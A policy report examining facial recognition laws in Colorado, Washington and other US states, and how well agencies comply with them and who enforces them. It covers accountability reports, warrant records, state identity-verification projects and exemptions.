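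The pause on new school contracts was due to end on 1 July 2025. That April, Polis signed SB 25-143, which let schools sign contracts for certain authorised uses and kept the prohibition for the rest. According to the Security Industry Association's *New Colorado Bill Approves Use of Facial Recognition Technology for School Security* (2025), the first draft would have banned the technology in schools entirely, and schools and the association's members opposed it. Under the final version, schools need consent before collecting biometric data and may use facial recognition surveillance on their grounds only when there is a legitimate safety risk.

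#### Whether Colorado's police followed the act

CPR News reported in July 2024, almost two years after the act took effect, that only six Colorado agencies, most of them very small, had full authorisation to use facial recognition in investigations. The police in Denver and Colorado Springs and the sheriffs of El Paso and Jefferson counties were not using it. Several other agencies were training staff and holding public meetings. CPR attributed the low number to the act's requirements, which supports both the police complaint that such laws deter agencies and the supporters' hope that they discourage casual use.

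Brighton, a city north-east of Denver, seems to have followed the steps. The Brighton Police Department's *Facial Recognition Accountability Report* (2024), dated 26 March, covers the subjects the act lists and names the software platform and the company that supplies its facial recognition. By July Brighton was among the six authorised agencies, which is consistent with the 90-day wait.

Aurora's police went further than the act requires. They posted reports on two systems, held three public meetings and asked the city council for permission. The council agreed 5–2 on 20 October 2025, according to Westword. Police and the local press both described the vote as a legal requirement, but the act requires only that the department file its documents with the council. Aurora's belief that it needed a vote gave elected officials the veto that Washington's House had wanted but failed to secure.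 Sentinel Colorado reported that a police commander told councillors the department had used facial recognition before the act without many guidelines or much transparency.

These cases show agencies preparing properly, but they provide much less evidence about what officers do once a system is running, or about agencies that never filed anything. The ACLU of Colorado objects that individuals have no express right to sue and that penalties are "largely unclear or non-existent". In November 2025, its *Law Enforcement in the Age of AI* listed facial recognition among several police technologies "now commonplace across Colorado". If that is right, either use spread quickly after the summer of 2024 or some agencies were using it without authorisation.

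### States that chose other rules

By the end of 2024, 15 states, including Washington and Colorado, had regulated facial recognition, according to a Tech Policy Press count that the ACLU of Colorado cites. Many of the others put less weight on what an agency publishes before it starts using the technology and more on whether police have a good enough reason for each search.

Massachusetts regulated facial recognition in a police reform law in December 2020. Police there generally need a court order, and must ask the state police, the FBI or the motor vehicle registry to run the search. In Washington, by contrast, a detective with a still photograph of a burglar can run a search without a judge's permission.

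Maine went further in 2021, banning most government use and letting police request a search only in limited cases, chiefly when they have probable cause to believe the person in the image committed a serious crime. It also gave people the right to sue, which Washington's legislators had removed. Utah's 2021 law limits police searches mainly to felonies, violent crimes and threats to life.

In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year later it replaced that rule with a list of permitted purposes and required software to score at least 98 percent for accuracy in federal tests, whereas Washington sets no minimum score.

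Maryland, where one of the 2020 copies had failed, passed a law on police use of facial recognition in 2024, with a different structure from Washington's. It restricts searches to listed crimes and forbids police to identify people in live video. Like the Washington and Colorado laws, it includes the rule about probable cause. That rule has spread more widely than the rest of the Washington law, perhaps because police say they already follow it. Its presence in another state's law doesn't prove that the state copied Washington, whose own version came from the failed moratorium bill.

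These laws restrain vendors in some states, but the rules differ in each one, and many states have no rules specifically on police use. The laws therefore fall short of the common legal minimum that Smith wanted.

### Bans inside Washington

The state law doesn't require local governments to allow facial recognition. In June 2021, a month before the law took effect, the King County Council voted unanimously to ban county agencies, including the sheriff's office, from using the technology. The ban doesn't apply to city police departments in the county, which includes Seattle and Microsoft's headquarters. In November 2021, voters in Bellingham, a city near the Canadian border, voted to ban their city government from using it.

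King County's ban attracted attention elsewhere as an alternative to the state's law. Montana legislators discussed following King County and San Francisco when deciding how to regulate facial recognition, according to StateScoop. One draft bill would have prohibited state and local agencies from using the technology, with some exceptions. The law Montana passed in 2023 allows police to use facial recognition but generally requires a warrant and limits searches to serious crimes.

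## Whether Washington agencies follow the law, and who enforces it

No Washington official is responsible for checking that agencies publish their reports or get warrants. The public record since July 2021 is thin. One state agency's notice of intent is easy to find, but no accountability reports are, and by mid-2023 judges had reported no surveillance warrants to the state courts' office. Few agencies may be using facial recognition, or some may be using it without completing the required paperwork. It is mostly impossible to tell which from the available evidence.

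### Who could notice a violation, and what they could do

State agencies file accountability reports with the Technology Services Board, but the board doesn't check whether they follow the law. The board's *Portfolio/Policy Subcommittee Meeting* (2020), a set of slides from that July, lists one duty for the board, posting the reports it receives. For the office of the state's chief information officer, which staffs the board, the slides list "no specific legislative requirements". The office still added a question about facial recognition to the instructions for agencies requesting money for technology, and planned a standard template for reports. The question could identify a state agency that wants new funding for a facial recognition system, but not a city police department that uses one.

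An earlier version of the bill would have made violations easier to spot. It would have required agencies to publish a yearly report of any complaints and any violations of their own rules, then hold community meetings about it within 60 days, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Bill establishing facial recognition regulations receives a hearing* (2020). The association objected to the number of reports and wanted a single annual one. The legislature instead dropped the annual report and kept the accountability report, which describes what an agency plans to do rather than what it has done.

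Criminal defendants are in the best position to challenge an unlawful search. If police arrested a man based only on a facial recognition match, his lawyer can argue that they lacked probable cause and ask the judge to exclude any evidence from the arrest. Exclusion is harder to argue for if the police had other evidence but never published an accountability report, because the law has no rule for evidence from an unreported system.

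The defendant also has to find out about the search. Suppose a detective gets a man's name from a facial recognition match and shows his photograph to the victim, who picks him out. The detective's report then mentions only the victim's identification. If nobody tells the man about the match before trial, the police have broken the law's disclosure rule, but his lawyer has no obvious way to discover the violation.

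Anyone else who wanted to sue would have to rely on general law, perhaps by asking a court to order an agency to publish a missing report. A judge might be reluctant to issue such an order. The House's version of the bill included a right to seek one, but the final version did not.

Journalists and campaigners can request documents under the state's public records law, as the ACLU did in 2018. The facial recognition law helps them a little by requiring agencies to keep records of their use of the technology. But under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.070* (2020), those records only have to be sufficient for auditing an agency's compliance with its own policies, and the law doesn't appoint an auditor.

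City and county councils have more practical power because they control budgets and can refuse contracts, but they have to know what their police are buying. Seattle passed a separate surveillance law in 2018. The city publishes a list of 26 technologies it uses, and a civilian board reviews its reports on them, according to Block's 2023 investigation for the news site Crosscut, *Federal aid is supercharging local WA police surveillance tech*. Residents of cities without such rules may never hear about a purchase. Federal spending data may not reveal it either, because governments can report such spending under a catch-all heading. For this reason, the data don't show that Yakima County used pandemic relief money to order almost 200 licence-plate readers.

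### What state agencies have filed

The one notice that is easy to find is *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents* (2023), by William Kehoe, director of WaTech, the state's technology agency. WaTech was planning to replace SecureAccess Washington, the login that residents use for many state services. Kehoe expected the options to include voiceprints or facial recognition, which residents could choose to use to prove their identity. He wrote that WaTech had held preliminary talks with the state's Office of Equity and its Department of Services for the Blind, and that it would follow the law's rules on accountability reports and community meetings if it decided to pursue facial recognition.

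WaTech gave notice while it was still exploring the idea, which is evidence that it took the law seriously. Kehoe's notice is a one-page letter that names no vendor or product, which shows how little a notice has to contain. Kehoe was also the state's chief information officer, and in 2020 the holder of that post chaired the Technology Services Board. If that was still true in 2023, he was notifying a board that he chaired.

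WaTech's *Monthly Project Status Update* (2025) reports that by early June 2025 the project team had bought an identity verification product, completed an AI risk assessment, and submitted privacy and security documents for review. The update doesn't mention an accountability report or facial recognition. Some identity checks don't use faces, but if this product does compare faces and the law covers it, WaTech needed to produce the report before buying it.

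Even a product that does compare faces might fall outside the law. Many online identity checks use software to compare a person's selfie with the photograph on their driving licence. The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW* (2020) defines "verification" as checking someone against a gallery in which they are already enrolled under a known identity. A vendor could argue that a licence the applicant has just uploaded is not a gallery. Kehoe seems to have assumed that the law would apply, since he promised to follow it when describing software to verify residents' identity.

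The same problem had come up earlier at the Employment Security Department, which pays unemployment benefits. In early 2022, it planned to use ID.me, a private identity-checking company whose facial recognition system the IRS had just dropped over privacy and equity concerns. The department said it didn't yet use ID.me for people claiming benefits but would start in June, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Washington to leverage ID.me's facial recognition tech for unemployment claims*.

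The Washington Employment Security Department's *Unemployment Insurance Advisory Committee Presentation* (2022) shows that by 25 March the department had paused the project and was consulting interested groups. Its staff still favoured ID.me, partly because people would have to prove their identity only once for several programmes. Their slides discuss fraud, access and "federal and state rules" on identity checks, but not the facial recognition law.

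If the law covered ID.me, the department should have filed a notice and written an accountability report before buying it. The department may have been allowed to delay the report, because the licences were part of a statewide contract and the law allowed a delay for systems used under a contract from before July 2021. It is also unclear when the partnership began. A guide for claimants on the department's website, written by ID.me (2020), describes it as already in place, but the department said in 2022 that it had not started. The company may have prepared the guide for a launch that hadn't happened yet. This evidence isn't enough to show that the department broke the law.

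Without an accountability report from a Washington agency, no comparison is possible with the reports that police in Brighton and Aurora, Colorado, produced. State agencies' reports belong on WaTech's website, but local agencies' reports belong on the websites of hundreds of councils and commissions, and nobody has to compile them. Failing to find a local agency's report is therefore weak evidence that the agency never wrote one.

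### Surveillance warrants

Judges' reports on warrants should be easier to count, because they all go to the Administrative Office of the Courts. A judge must report which officer and agency applied, how long the surveillance lasted, and the kind of public places where it happened. In 2023 the office told Block that it had received no such reports since the law passed.

Block also asked courts in King, Pierce and Spokane counties for copies of the warrants themselves. Courts in King and Spokane said they couldn't search for this type of warrant. A Pierce County clerk looked through a batch and found none. Gary Ernsdorff, a supervising prosecutor in King County who works closely with police, didn't know of any and was confident he would have heard about them.

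These answers suggest, but don't prove, that police rarely or never obtained such warrants in the law's first two years. Judges report a warrant only after it expires or they refuse to issue it, so they would not yet have reported any that were still active. Ernsdorff also cautioned that the warrants would probably be sealed to avoid alerting the person under surveillance. And when a judge files no report, the courts' office can't tell whether the judge forgot or had nothing to report.

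The bigger limitation is that the count leaves out every search that doesn't need a warrant, such as comparing burglary photographs with a department's mugshots. Police also don't have to report to the courts' office when they use live facial recognition to identify someone in an emergency. The demographic summaries that agencies must give their councils have the same gap, since an agency that never applies for a warrant has nothing to summarise.

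### Where there is evidence of use

The Atlas of Surveillance, a database of police technology compiled by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists several systems in Washington. Block's investigation adds others. Some may need an accountability report, but none has been proven to violate the law.

| System | Evidence | Position under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State University police | Undated entry in the Atlas, with no vendor | Covered; an old contract would delay the report |
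| Police in Auburn, Bellevue, Kirkland and Redmond | Experiments since at least 2016; recent use unclear | Covered; an old contract would delay the report |
| Spokane County sheriff's video software | Bought in 2023, with facial recognition to be disabled | Covered only if the sheriff uses facial recognition |
| Department of Licensing | Checks licence photographs for duplicates | Exempt |
| US Customs and Border Protection at Seattle-Tacoma airport | In use by March 2019 | Federal agency, so not covered |

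The university police are the clearest lead, but the Atlas entry states only that they have a facial recognition programme. If they started it after July 2021, they should first have filed a notice and published a report. If they started earlier and have since stopped, they may never have had to do either.

The evidence about the four city departments comes from emails the ACLU published. All four cities are in King County, but the county's ban doesn't apply to city police. Any contract from 2016 has probably come up for renewal by now, and renewal ends the exemption. A department that still uses the same system would therefore probably have to publish a report.

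Spokane County's case shows that oversight depends heavily on what an agency tells its elected officials. The sheriff's office wanted to spend $150,000 on BriefCam software that can search days of video in minutes, as part of a $5 million surveillance centre paid for mainly with federal relief money. BriefCam advertises facial recognition, but deputies said they had asked for that feature to be disabled. When the county commissioners considered the purchase in May 2023, Commissioner Chris Jordan told the others that the feature would not be used under the contract. Nobody else discussed the purchase publicly, and the commissioners approved it unanimously.

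If the feature stays off, the county doesn't owe a report. But the law doesn't assign anyone outside the sheriff's office to check that it's off. If a future sheriff turned it on, the law would require a notice, a report and a 90-day wait, but the commissioners would be relying on the sheriff to tell them.

The Department of Licensing is exempt from the law, but police face a stricter rule for using its system than for searching their own mugshots. According to the Atlas, the department doesn't let outside agencies search the system directly. It runs a photograph for police only if they have a court order, to check whether the person holds a licence under another name.

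A federal plan could make the law's exemptions more important. *DHS document shares plan to give local police department's facial recognition tech* (Anderson and Martínez, June 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security document with plans to supply the technology to local police, which would expand surveillance by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration police. A Washington police department that accepted the technology would normally need an accountability report even if it paid nothing, because the law covers use as well as purchase.

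The department might instead claim the exemption for partnerships with a federal agency that carry out a congressional mandate, though it is unclear whether this plan would qualify. If it did, the department would have to tell its council about the system, but the rest of the law would not apply, including the warrant rule and the ban on targeting people by immigration status. A separate state law would still forbid officers from stopping people solely for immigration enforcement.

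### Attempts to assess or change the law

It is unclear whether legislators ever commissioned the Ruckelshaus Center study that Inslee suggested when he vetoed the task force.

Some of the later criticism has come from legal scholarship. *Facial Recognition Technology and Wrongful Arrests in the Digital Policing Era* (2025), an online Washington Law Review essay, proposes a new state law limiting police use. It argues that the software is biased from its development, particularly in failing to identify women and people of colour accurately, and that limits matter most when police rely entirely on a match. The 2020 law prevents police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. But a detective can still rely entirely on a match when deciding whom to investigate, and a false one can lead her to present an innocent person to an eyewitness as a suspect.

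The legislature did not amend the law in its first two years in force. The copy of the chapter that the state certified in September 2023 cites only the original 2020 act in its history notes, which would not list failed bills. The ACLU of Washington made the same complaint in 2023 as in 2020, when its technology policy director, Jennifer Lee, told Block that agencies faced no penalty for ignoring the transparency rules.

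### Why a newspaper called the technology "virtually unregulated"

In July 2026, the headline of The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) described facial recognition as "virtually unregulated in Washington." The phrase seems to refer to private businesses, which the 2020 law doesn't cover. The headline also mentions shopping, and the article's summary describes a building in downtown Spokane that scans the face of everyone who walks in.

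Two other state laws do apply to businesses, and Washington State's 2023 training slides compare them. The older one regulates companies' use of biometric identifiers and generally requires consent, but it exempts security uses, so a shop scanning faces to catch thieves may not need to ask its customers. It also excludes data generated from photographs and video, and customers can't sue under it.

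The newer law, the My Health My Data Act, is much stricter. Its definition of health data includes biometric data, such as face images from which software can extract a template. Businesses need people's voluntary, opt-in consent, and people can ask to see or delete their data and can sue. "Virtually unregulated" is therefore an overstatement, at least on paper. Under the act, a shopper may have a right to sue a business that scans her face without permission, but the 2020 law gives her no right to sue if a police department scans her face illegally.
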